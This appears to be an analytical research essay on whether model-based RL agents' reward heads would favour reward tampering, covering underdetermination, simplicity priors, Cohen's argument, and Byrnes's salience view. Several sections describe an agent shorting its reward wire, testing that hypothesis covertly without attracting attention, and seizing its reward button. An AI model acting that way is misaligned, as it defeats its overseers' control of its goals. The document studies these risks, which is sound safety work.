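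In the button example, a person in the laboratory could tell the agent that a shorted wire should get a reward of 0. The theorem does not cover such evidence, because it does not pass through the shorted wire, but a reward head trained only on the register never receives it.

### How far reward data identify a reward function

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study a related question, assuming unlimited data. For each kind of data, they work out which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same. One kind of data is the exact discounted total reward of every possible trajectory from a starting state. Two kinds of change to the reward function leave all of these totals the same.

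One freedom in the reward is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\Phi$ is any function that is zero at the starting states. The added terms cancel along a trajectory, so its total reward does not change. The other is that the reward for any transition the agent cannot reach may take any value.

Dreamer and MuZero record the reward at each step, which removes the ambiguity from shaping. The data still don't determine the rewards for unseen transitions, and there are more of these in practice than in the theorem, which assumes unlimited data that include every reachable transition. In the button example, the agent can reach the wire, but its finite record contains no transition in which it does.

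Ambiguity about unreachable transitions is harmless if the learned reward function only guides behaviour in the same environment, because no plan can include those transitions, but it matters if the function is used in a different environment. Skalse and colleagues note that if the reachable states differ greatly between the two environments, the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. Much the same problem arises when a planner simulates opening the wall, because its reward head must then score states that were not reached in training, even though the environment is the same.

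Their work also suggests a partial remedy. Combining two kinds of data that leave different things undetermined reduces the ambiguity more than using either alone, and data from several environments can also reduce it. In the button example, using several environments would mean training the agent in rooms with different wiring. The rewards would still come from each room's register, however, so the extra data would tend to favour the register rule.

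### Networks that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

The proof shows that rival functions exist, but not that training produces them. Researchers usually test for this by training several networks that differ only in random seed, which sets their starting weights or the order of the data.

In 2020 D'Amour and colleagues did this with 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. On the standard ImageNet test, the copies' average accuracy was 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the corrupted ones. They found similar variation in language models and medical classifiers, including one for retinal images that was tested on photos from a type of camera absent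 from its training data.

Later experiments used reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, by pretraining five networks from scratch and fine-tuning each five times. The largest models picked the preferred summary 71.4 percent of the time on familiar data, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time in both summarization and dialogue. Their rankings diverged further as a language model was trained to maximise one reward model's score.

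In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) use a set-up closer to a reward head on a fixed latent state. They attached ten linear heads to one frozen language model and trained them all on the same preferences. The variance of the ten scores for a single response averaged more than 4, a standard deviation of about 2. In the standard model of preferences, a difference of 2 between two responses means that people prefer the higher-scoring one 88 percent of the time. The heads also differed in how far apart they placed good and bad responses, so different zero points do not explain all of the spread. However, the ensemble trained for only half a pass through the data at a low learning rate, so some of the spread may be left over from the starting weights.

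Corrupted images and chatbot responses differ less from the training data than a rewired reward channel does, and some of their features varied in training. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment most like the table of rival rules. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, they trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, while every invalid string failed both tests. A network could therefore learn to count or to check the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings like those in training.

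The researchers then tested strings with equal counts but improper nesting, such as one that begins with a closing parenthesis. Most networks fell into two clusters, one following the counting rule and the other the nesting rule. A smaller third cluster judged the new strings by their first symbol alone. These networks did not use that shortcut on familiar data, where their accuracy was high, because it would have failed on half of the invalid training strings. For networks with two or three layers, the random seed helped determine which rule they followed.

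### From undetermined to arbitrary

The main objection to the underdetermination argument is that a network's architecture, starting weights and training method heavily favour some fitting functions over others. So although half of the 16,384 on-off rules give the shorted wire a score of 1, a score of 1 is not necessarily as likely as 0. The parentheses experiment shows this bias as well as divergence. Every one-layer network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, learned the counting rule, even though the nesting rule fit the data equally well.

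So underdetermination alone cannot support a prediction that the score will be high, low or random. Such a prediction also needs a premise about which predictors training tends to produce. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, for instance, supply one when they compare the hypothesis that reward follows the intended state of the world with the hypothesis that it follows the signal itself.

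It also helps to separate three meanings of "arbitrary":

| Meaning | What it says about the shorted wire | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained by data | Functions with equal training error give different scores | Construct two such functions |
| Variable between runs | Heads trained with different seeds give different scores | Train several heads and compare |
| Unpredictable by us | People cannot forecast the score from what they know about the head and its training | Make forecasts, then run the head |

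The proof shows only that the training data do not constrain the score. Variation in the score between training runs is a property of the training procedure, and researchers can measure it. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) defines agreement in a given context as the negative of the expected difference between the predictions of two randomly drawn training runs. For a reward head, the natural counterpart is the expected squared difference between the scores that two heads, trained with independently drawn seeds, give the same state. This equals twice the variance of the score across seeds.

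The linear predictor makes the distinction concrete. Since O, B, W and M are always equal in training, gradient descent changes their four weights by equal amounts until they add up to 1. If the starting weights are $w^0$, the final score for the shorted wire is

$$\hat{r} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_W^0 + w_M^0 - w_O^0 - w_B^0\right)$$

If all weights start at zero, the score is 0.5 in every run. Any score is consistent with the training data, but anyone who knows the training procedure can predict this one. With independent random starting weights of mean zero and standard deviation 0.1, the score averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Weight decay would gradually erase the differences between runs. Real reward heads are not linear functions of four clean variables, so 0.5 does not predict their scores.

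Predictors that score tampering differently may still lead an agent to the same decision. If the alternative is one finished task in 16 steps, the agent would choose tampering when it scores above 0.064 per step, and nearly every linear predictor with these starting weights would score it above that. If honest work earned 1 at every step, nearly all of these predictors would score tampering too low for the agent to choose it.

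Agreement between runs is equally weak evidence that a score is sound. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining several reward models reduced the damage from individual errors but could not remove errors that all the models shared, such as high scores for a long reply that failed to answer the question. If every reward head gave the shorted wire a score of 1, comparing them would not expose the error. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports a similar effect when people give AI coding models vague instructions. Repeated answers often settle on a single interpretation, which leaves no sign that the instructions were ambiguous.

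Scores that vary between seeds may still be predictable for a particular network. Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar strings from which parts of familiar strings its attention weighted most. They studied hundreds of small networks and knew the candidate rules in advance, and they expect the method to be harder to apply to larger models.

Anyone who can produce the latent state for a shorted wire can find a trained reward head's score more directly, by running the head on that state. A designer could also train many heads and keep one that gives low scores to a test set of tampered states, but it is uncertain whether that head would give low scores to other forms of tampering. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examined a similar kind of selection, using the share of inputs for which a proof guarantees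 that small changes will not alter a classifier's answer. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 0.966. For networks trained on images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311.

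## Simplicity and the case for a high score

Many rules fit the same rewards, but a learning method biased toward simple rules may still consistently arrive at the same one. If the simplest rule ties reward to the register, the reward head will give the shorted wire a high score. The best-known argument that an advanced agent will come to expect reward from tampering relies partly on such a premise.

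### The message and what it refers to

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from observations such as rewards. When people send it a large reward because they like something about the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and no observation can refute this conclusion.

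Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Reward equals the number on the box in what Cohen calls the distal model, and the number in the camera's image in the proximal model. The two numbers have always matched, so both models fit every past reward.

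In the button example, the distal model corresponds to the hypothesis that reward follows the finished task (the task hypothesis), and the proximal model to the hypothesis that reward follows the register (the delivery hypothesis). An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019), describes nearly the same pair. An agent could model the world as producing either the reward a human operator gives or the reward stored in the computer's memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both kinds of model can predict equally well.

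### What each premise contributes

Cohen defends the premises one by one in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. Four concern what the agent predicts and whether it runs a test. Two more concern whether it could seize control of its reward against human resistance. These two matter for Cohen's conclusion about catastrophe but not for the score the predictor gives to tampering.

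The argument starts from the premise that an advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a long series of new video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to guess early what produces points, test the guess and use the result. People can think of the delivery hypothesis, so an agent this capable should think of it too. Without this premise, the agent might never form the hypothesis, because it could succeed at a narrow task through habits that earned reward in training, without representing where reward comes from.

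Cohen also assumes that the agent has no large inductive bias against the delivery hypothesis, since the agent could think of the hypothesis and still dismiss it immediately. This premise about simplicity is fairly weak, because it only requires that the delivery hypothesis not be far more complex than the alternative.

Cohen thinks this premise fails for an agent that has only ever played chess. "Reward comes from winning" is short, whereas the alternative has to describe the Earth, a computer on it, and a memory cell in the computer that records who won. An agent that works in the physical world has to model things like computers and cameras anyway, so including the memory cell adds little complexity. If the premise fails, the agent gives tampering a low score and has no reason to check it. Even with deliberately optimistic estimates, Cohen gave only a 25 percent chance that the premise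 would fail for at least 35 percent of the very advanced agents run by people who take no precautions against this problem.

The agent must also plan rationally under uncertainty, which includes knowing when information is worth the effort of getting it. A test is pointless if one hypothesis is a billion times more likely than the other and only the next five rewards matter, but an easy test is worthwhile if both are plausible and the agent will act for a long time. An agent without this trait could consider both hypotheses and never find out which is right. Cohen has designed such an agent, which is pessimistic about what it does not know, and thinks that agents trained to stay close to human behaviour might also lack the trait.

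Finally, the agent must be able to run the test with little effort and little lost reward. In the magic box example, it could put a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, describes an agent that gets reward when its camera detects a smile, so it glues a photograph of a smiling person to the lens. In the button example, the agent would short the wire once. If the reward arrives, the task hypothesis is false. A chess program has few moves it could use for a similar test. An agent that cares only about the next few rewards would lose a large share of them to the experiment, and an agent that has stopped learning could not use the result.

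Together, these premises imply that the agent runs the test and that the result produces the high score. They allow the score for tampering to be quite low before the test, as long as it is high enough to make the test worthwhile.

### A memory location behind every success

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI with no chance to tamper during training may later reinterpret its past rewards as the output of a particular mechanism. They say the "uniquely correct" way to generalize is to expect high reward from controlling that mechanism.

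They consider an AI that receives many kinds of requests and gets a reward for satisfying each. A simple agent might associate reward with each kind of success separately, but an agent that understands its own computer could notice that a high value went into the same memory location every time. They compare this second agent to a bear that has learned tricks for fish, grows up, and realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hands.

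Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe each task and 200 bits to describe the memory location. A list of the tasks is the shorter explanation of the rewards when there are 5 tasks (100 bits), but not when there are 50 (1,000 bits). However, "the person pressed the button" also covers all 50 tasks with one rule, and under that rule the shorted wire scores 0. Training on many different tasks therefore favours one general rule over a long list, but it does not favour the memory location over the button.

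The word "correct" is fair if it refers to forecasting, since the register would hold 1. The reward record alone doesn't justify "uniquely", because other rules fit it equally well. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that had never tampered would need to understand computing and machine learning very well to expect tampering to work. They think AI systems will acquire this understanding because AI companies are working to make them better at AI research.

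An agent that knows how its software reads reward has evidence against the task hypothesis, so it no longer needs simplicity to choose between the two hypotheses. The case for a high score is therefore much stronger for a system that has learned about computers from other sources than for a reward head trained only on a robot's observations and rewards.

### Counting simplicity in bits

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives a standard way to measure how much simplicity favours a hypothesis. A description language assigns each predictor a length in bits, and at most $2^k$ predictors can have a length of $k$ or less. The minimum description length rule picks the shortest predictor that fits the data. A more gradual version gives each predictor a prior probability proportional to $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is its length, so every extra bit halves its prior probability.

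Let $L_O$ be the length of the task hypothesis, $L_M$ the length of the delivery hypothesis, and $\Delta = L_M - L_O$. Both fit the training rewards perfectly, so the data do not change their relative odds. If these are the only two candidates, the expected score for the shorted wire is

$$\hat{r} = 1 \cdot P(M) + 0 \cdot P(O) = \frac{2^{-L_M}}{2^{-L_M} + 2^{-L_O}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\Delta}}$$

If the delivery hypothesis is 5 bits longer than the task hypothesis, the task hypothesis is 32 times as probable and the score is 1/33, or about 0.03. If the delivery hypothesis is 5 bits shorter, the score is 32/33, or about 0.97. The table also shows the total score over 16 imagined steps with Dreamer's discount, for comparison with the return of 1 for finishing the task once.

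| Delivery hypothesis is | Score per step | Total over 16 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits longer | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 5 bits longer | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| Equally long | 0.5 | 7.8 |
| 5 bits shorter | 0.97 | 15.2 |

This planner values the two plans equally when the delivery hypothesis is about 3.9 bits longer, so very small differences in length can determine whether it tampers.

These scores are averages over two hypotheses. The minimum description length rule selects only the shorter one, so it would give the shorted wire a score of 0 when the delivery hypothesis is 5 bits longer and 1 when it is 5 bits shorter. A trained head is also a single function. If training picked hypotheses with the probabilities above, an average of 0.03 could mean that one head in 33 gives the shorted wire a score of 1 and the rest give it 0.

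Errors in the reward record can easily outweigh a difference of a few bits in the length of two rules. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as minimizing the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to describe the data once the rule is known. Their theory predicts that a learner will switch from a simple rule to a complex one when it has enough data for the better fit to save more bits than the longer rule adds. In a partly synthetic test, neural networks changed the features they used in the order the theory predicted.

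Suppose the person forgets to press the button after one success in 1,000 episodes. The task hypothesis now needs a note that identifies the exception, which takes about $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. If the delivery hypothesis was 5 bits longer before, it is now about 5 bits shorter than the task hypothesis with its note, and its score rises from 0.03 to 0.97. However, the button rule explains the forgotten press equally well and still gives the shorted wire 0.

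### When a test is worth its cost

The same probabilities show when an agent that values information would short the wire as an experiment. Suppose honest work earns 1 every 16 steps, and a test takes 10 steps during which the agent earns nothing. If the delivery hypothesis is true, the agent earns 1 at every later step. If it is false, the agent goes back to work. With $T$ steps left and a probability $p$ for the delivery hypothesis, testing has the higher expected return when

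$$p\,(T - 10)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16}\right) > \tfrac{10}{16}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1.5\,(T - 10)}$$

The left side of the first inequality is the expected gain from tampering after the test, and the right side is the work lost during the test.

| Steps left | Probability needed | Extra length the delivery hypothesis can have |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.11 | 3 bits |
| 100 | 0.007 | 7 bits |
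| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 10.5 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 | 20.5 bits |

When the delivery hypothesis is 5 bits longer, a planner that compares predicted rewards over 16 steps leaves the wire alone. An agent that assigns the same score of 0.03, but values information and has 100 steps left, tests the wire. A low score is therefore much weaker protection against the agent in Cohen's argument than against a planner that only compares predicted rewards.

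The calculation assumes that nobody reacts to the test. If people noticed it and switched the agent off, the agent would lose all its later reward, which could outweigh the benefit of the test even with a long future. Cohen replies that a sufficiently capable agent could usually find an experiment that sacrifices little reward and does not attract attention. This is plausible for an agent with many possible actions, but it makes the premise that such tests exist depend heavily on how closely people watch the agent.

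### Simple in which language?

The length of a hypothesis depends on the language used to describe it, as with Goodman's green and grue. If a language has a 3-bit word for "register" and an 8-bit one for "task done", the delivery hypothesis is 5 bits shorter. If the word lengths are swapped, it is 5 bits longer, and the expected score falls from 0.97 to 0.03 even though the agent's experience is the same.

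A standard result in the theory of computation limits this effect. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ in length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is the length of a program that translates between the languages. But a translator is usually far longer than 5 bits, so the result does not settle a close comparison.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that the choice of language is part of a learner's inductive bias. Theorems in classical learning theory show that if a whole class of models is simple enough, error on the training data is a good guide to error on new data from the same source. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual model. Without one, they say, a preference for simple models is an assumption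 about which models are good and needs its own justification.

The missing theorem matters more for justifying a reward head's output than for predicting it. If training reliably produced simple functions, that could determine the score for the shorted wire whether or not simple functions tend to be right. The dependence on language is a bigger problem, because without a fixed language for measuring simplicity, it is unclear what score to predict.

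The best reply is to let the agent's existing knowledge determine the language. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, mentions a similar proposal by Aram Ebtekar, Marcus Hutter and Danica Sutherland to measure the length of programs that can use all the information already available. Cohen's contrast between chess and the physical world fits this approach well. If an agent's world model already contains computers, a rule about a memory cell can refer to something the model already describes.

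The same knowledge also shortens the task hypothesis, since a model that represents computers probably also represents desks, doors and finished jobs. The reply therefore makes it plausible that the two hypotheses have similar lengths, which is all Cohen's premise requires. A high score before any test would require the delivery hypothesis to be shorter, and the reply does not show that it is.

Designers can also choose the language to suit their purposes. In their 2019 paper, Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that works in a sealed room with an operator and maximizes only the reward in the current episode, which ends when the door opens. Such an agent might still give weight to a world model in which it could trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the memory cell holding its reward. Their prior penalizes such models by multiplying a world model's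 weight by a number $\beta$, less than 1, for every cell of memory the model needs during an episode. With $\beta = 1/2$, each cell adds a one-bit penalty.

Modelling the room and the outside world together should take more memory than modelling the room alone. Assuming that this holds for every sufficiently accurate model, the probability that the agent eventually stops using models with such an outside route provably approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, because it has to consider an enormous range of possible worlds. Still, the result shows that a designer can, at least in theory, make some tampering hypotheses count as complex.

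Cohen discussed a more practical version on the podcast Hear This Idea. During training, people could sometimes put a sheet of paper in front of the camera and press a button that marks the reward as invalid. The proximal model can still fit this data if it becomes "reward equals the number on camera, unless someone presses the button", but the exception makes it longer, while the distal model stays the same. Cohen wondered whether enough complications of this kind could make an agent dismiss the proximal model, and left it as a question for research.

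### Simplicity inside a network

Neural networks are measurably biased towards simple functions. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argue that this bias comes from how a network's weights determine its function. Random weights are much more likely to produce a simple function than a complex one.

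Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this for functions that take seven on-off inputs and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible input combinations and therefore $2^{128}$ such functions. They drew a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded how often each function appeared. A function's probability fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose, which they measured by how much a compression method could shorten its list of 128 outputs.

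They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. A learner that chose at random among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training set did no better than chance, while networks with a strong preference for simplicity did well when the target was simple. In networks with tanh units, a common type, the preference weakened when the initial weights were more widely spread, and the networks usually learned functions more complex than the target. With a narrow spread, the most common result was simpler than the target. A network's preference for simplicity therefore depends partly on design choices unrelated to the task.

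This bias concerns which outputs a network gives for its inputs, not where those inputs come from. Suppose a reward head reads O, B, W and M as four separate inputs, and the designers draw the starting weights for each from the same distribution. Swapping any two inputs leaves the distribution of functions unchanged, so the rules "reward equals O", "reward equals B", "reward equals W" and "reward equals M" are equally probable. Two of these rules give the shorted wire 0 and two give it 1, so the average is 0.5. The rule with a −10 penalty combines three of the inputs and should be rarer. The bias helps exclude contrived rules, but it does not favour the register over the task.

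Someone might reply that training pushes networks towards short programs, so that simplicity in weights and simplicity in theories amount to the same thing. Musat's theorem is the best support for this. It concerns looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can in principle run any program, with weights stored at a fixed precision. The size of a network's weights, on a suitable scale, is its weight norm. Musat proves that the smallest norm with which such a network can compute a function $f$ approaches

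$$\frac{K(f)}{\log_2 K(f)}$$

as $f$ grows more complex, where $K(f)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $f$. Weight decay would then favour functions with short programs.

The theorem links weights to programs, but it can't determine what score a reward predictor gives a shorted wire. It describes the best possible network and does not show that training finds it. It also establishes only that the ratio of the two quantities approaches 1, and in a program of thousands of bits, a difference of 5 bits barely changes that ratio. A typical reward head is a small network without loops, so the theorem does not cover it. Musat found that random weights seem unlikely to reproduce the prior in which a program's probability halves with each added bit of length.

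### Hypotheses the latent state cannot express

A reward head can use only what its latent state encodes. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* describes a simple way to build such limits into a description language by giving infinite length to every predictor outside the permitted class. If the latent state has no information about the wire or the register, the delivery hypothesis has infinite length for this head. In the two-hypothesis calculation, that hypothesis then has probability 0 and tampering gets a score of 0, however short the hypothesis would be in English.

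Cohen would reply that advanced agents are likely to use world models already trained on large amounts of other data. Such a model might encode computers, wires and memory even if the agent's own rewards never depended on them separately. This is reasonable to expect of a general-purpose agent, but the argument then depends on what the model has learned to represent. Steven Byrnes starts by asking what the model has learned and reaches the opposite conclusion about the button and the wire.

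Encoding some of the facts may not be enough. If the latent state represents the button and the shorted wire but not the register, the delivery hypothesis becomes "reward follows the button or the short", because either one puts a 1 in the register. This rule is longer than "reward follows the button", and its extra clause never improved a prediction in training. An agent that understood circuits could work out what the register would hold, but the head could use that result only if the world model had computed it and included it in the latent state.

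### A head does not run tests

The agent in Cohen's argument keeps several hypotheses, assigns them probabilities and looks for evidence. A reward head only outputs a number, and an output of 0.03 doesn't necessarily mean that anything in the agent assigns a 3 percent probability to the delivery hypothesis. It might come from a slightly misplaced boundary between high and low rewards, or from weights that never mattered in training.

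Dreamer and MuZero also don't calculate what they would gain by finding out where reward comes from. If the head gives the shorted wire a low score, nothing in the standard designs would lead them to run a ten-step experiment to check it. The premise about rational planning under uncertainty is therefore false for these agents in their usual form, so the prediction that they will deliberately test the delivery hypothesis fails too.

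Cohen would say that this describes current designs and that more capable agents will have to reason about the source of reward. Designers might build in that ability explicitly, or training might produce it because agents that have it get more reward. The video game example is persuasive because an agent that succeeds at one unfamiliar game after another must use early rewards to infer what each game rewards, even if no component is labeled "hypothesis". This inference could happen in the world model's running memory, and the reward head could read the result.

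Ordinary regression can train a head to make predictions that resemble a weighted average over hypotheses. Suppose that in half of the training games, collecting coins earns 1 and reaching the exit earns 0, and in the other half the rewards are swapped. While the agent cannot tell which kind of game it is playing, the prediction for reaching the exit that minimizes squared error is 0.5, the average over both kinds. After the first informative reward, a head with access to the agent's memory can predict 0 or 1, depending on the game.

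The head would give the shorted wire a sensible probability in this way only if the training games included comparable uncertainty about how reward reaches the agent. For example, one game might give reward for reaching a goal, while another gives reward whenever a display shows that the goal was reached, even if it wasn't. If the display was always correct in training, the average over games would not determine how much weight the head should give to the display alone.

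## Learned features and the button-and-wire dispute

The simplicity argument predicts the score by comparing the lengths of rival hypotheses. Another way is to ask which features of a situation the trained network relies on. A reward head might take input from a world model that represents wires and memory in detail, yet base its output almost entirely on whether a person presses a button. It would then give the shorted wire a low score, because nobody has pressed the button.

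### Byrnes and the commenter

Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of model-based reinforcement learning agents, defends this view in the comments under *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He expects an agent to end up wanting noticeable things in the world that have tended to come just before reward. If reward arrives whenever someone presses a big red button, an agent that can see the button will probably want it pressed, and will seize control of it if possible. The agent will not necessarily want to break open the wall and short the button's wire.

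A commenter asks whether this still holds if the agent already knew during training that buttons are often connected to wires. Byrnes says he was assuming that it knew, and imagines an agent that keeps a drawer of similar buttons in its basement and wires them up for its own projects. Such an agent understands what a short would do, but it need not find causing one attractive.

The commenter calls this "awfully delicate". A very simple agent would enjoy watching videos of someone pressing the button, and a somewhat smarter one would care about the real button. A still smarter one would notice that a wire leads from the button to its own reward circuit. Designers would have to make the agent care about exactly the right link in this chain.

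Byrnes has a good answer about the videos. The agent keeps learning, so it watches a video, gets no reward and loses interest. But this learning cannot steer the agent away from the wire, because shorting the wire does deliver reward. Byrnes accepts that only the evaluation the agent holds before its first try can keep it from shorting the wire. An agent that prizes the working button could object both that the short would ruin the button and that it would make the agent stop caring about the button.

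Alex Turner's earlier essay *Reward is not the optimization target* makes a related argument about an agent trained to pick up trash. The agent has no motive to press its own reward button, because reward has strengthened its thoughts about trash but never a thought about obtaining reward. The argument is strongest for agents in which reward only adjusts behaviour. A planner with a reward head already selects plans by predicted reward, so its choice depends on whether the head predicts reward for picking up trash or for pressing the button.

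### How far the drug analogy goes

Byrnes's main evidence is the analogy with people who avoid addictive drugs. The post adds that some people even take medicines such as disulfiram or naltrexone to fight an addiction. They are in effect editing their reward function to agree with what they already value.

The commenter draws the opposite lesson from the same behaviour, arguing that people refuse drugs because evolution, a separate learning process that ran over many generations, equipped them to care about the real world. An agent with only its own reinforcement learning would lack that protection. Byrnes replies that the human brain runs on reinforcement learning and people still refuse drugs, so reinforcement learning does not imply drug-taking.

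The analogy shows that a learner can understand that an act would be highly rewarding and still decide against it. It is a weaker guide to what the agent at the button will do, because people have jobs, friends and health to lose, and other people have warned them about drugs. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes examines a plan to control an AI with such a button, though he considers the plan terrible. To make the button a strong motive, he suggests weakening the AI's other motives or switching them off. When a commenter points out that addicts often want to stop wanting the drug, Byrnes attributes this to their many competing drives. An agent without those drives has much less reason to reject the wire.

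A low score for the wire is also little reassurance if the agent takes over the button. Byrnes expects a powerful AI trained this way to seize the button and perhaps build a robot to press it, or build more buttons. He does not claim to know which, because predicting how a learned function generalizes outside its training data is "always hard".

### A value function and a reward head

Byrnes's argument is about the value function, and only part of it applies to a reward head. In his model of the brain, a plan is appealing if it contains ideas that have tended to come before reward, and a person can find it appealing without predicting how they will feel. Dreamer and MuZero, by contrast, always include predicted reward when they score a plan.

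Part of his argument depends on timing. An event gains value if it reliably comes just before reward, but a reward head predicts only the current step's reward, so a feature gains no advantage there by coming early. If the person presses the button one step before the register changes, an accurate head outputs 0 at the press and 1 at the next step, while the value function is already high at the press.

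The other part depends on salience, meaning how prominent a feature is to the network. If several features predict reward equally well, training may lead the network to rely mainly on the most prominent one. This could also happen in a reward head.

### A linear head with features of different sizes

The linear predictor from the underdetermination argument shows how salience affects the score. Let each variable $v_i$ be 0 or 1, and let the latent state encode it with size $a_i$, so that the head's output is

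$$\hat{r} = \sum_i w_i a_i v_i$$

The constant term is again 0, and the successful episodes now require $\sum_i w_i a_i = 1$. Among the sets of weights that satisfy this, gradient descent from zero reaches the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Minimising that sum under the constraint makes each weight proportional to the size of its feature, which gives

$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j^2}, \qquad w_i a_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

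The second expression is the feature's share of the credit, or how much it adds to the output when its variable is 1.

With all four features at size 1, each weight is 1/4. The shorted wire, which turns on only W and M, gets the same score as before:

$$\hat{r} = 0 + 0 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = 0.5$$

The head gives tampering half the full score because training divided the credit equally among four features that always appeared together, and two of them are present. The score does not represent a 50 percent chance that tampering will work.

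Now suppose O and B have size 3 while W and M still have size 1. The squares add up to 9 + 9 + 1 + 1 = 20, so O and B each get a share of 0.45, and W and M each get 0.05. The shorted wire gets 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. Because shares depend on the square of size, a feature three times as large gets nine times the credit. Byrnes expects this outcome, but the score may not be low enough to keep a planner from tampering. In the earlier comparison with one finished task in 16 steps, a planner preferred tampering when it scored above about 0.064 per step. O and B would have to be about 3.8 times as large as W and M to bring the score below that.

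Finally, let all the features have size 1 again, and suppose the agent shorts the wire with a stronger current that writes 10 to the register instead of 1. The output is

$$\hat{r} = \tfrac14 \cdot 1 + \tfrac14 \cdot 10 = 2.75$$

The predicted score of 2.75 is higher than any reward in training. The register held only 0 or 1 during training, so the head never learned to cap its output at 1. If the agent's software reads the 10 as reward, 2.75 is an underestimate, but it still makes tampering score higher than any honest plan. Larger O and B features lower the score, but writing a larger number can offset this. With O and B at size 3, writing 10 scores 0.55 and writing 100 scores 5.05.

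The same weights also score an agent that presses the button itself without doing the task. B, W and M are then all 1, so the score is 0.75 with equal features and 0.55 with O and B at size 3. A prominent button makes the wire less attractive, but pressing the button still scores over half as much as finishing the task.

### Evidence on which features networks use

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Bengio and colleagues describe the best-known demonstration, by Lauro Langosco and colleagues, which used the video game CoinRun. The agent received reward only for collecting a coin, which in training was always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent relied on the coin's usual location instead of the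 coin itself. The experiment tested the agent's behaviour, so it does not show what a reward head trained on the same game would have predicted.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two reasons why a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets from two hidden quantities and made one more available by scaling up its part of the input. When both quantities predicted the right class 90 percent of the time, networks relied more on the more available one. With a large enough difference in scale, networks relied on it too much even when it predicted the right class only 85 percent of the time and the other quantity did so 90 percent of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward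 the more available quantity.

In another test, the two quantities set the colours of a circle and a square. A standard image classifier favoured whichever shape covered more of the picture. This supports Byrnes if the agent learns about its reward channel from camera images, because a person's hand on a button takes up some pixels and a wire inside a wall takes up none.

Hermann and colleagues found little such bias in linear models, which seems to contradict the result for the linear head above. In their data, however, the two quantities sometimes disagreed, so a linear model could learn how much each one mattered and adjust its weights to cancel the difference in scale. O, B, W and M never disagree in training, so feature size, rather than the data, determines the split among them. For wide networks with one nonlinear layer, Hermann and colleagues derived, under several approximations,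 a bias towards the more available of two equally predictive features.

Further training may not remove the bias. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measures a feature's availability by how closely it matches the patterns a network fits fastest. Its theory for linear networks implies that more available features keep a larger influence even after training converges.

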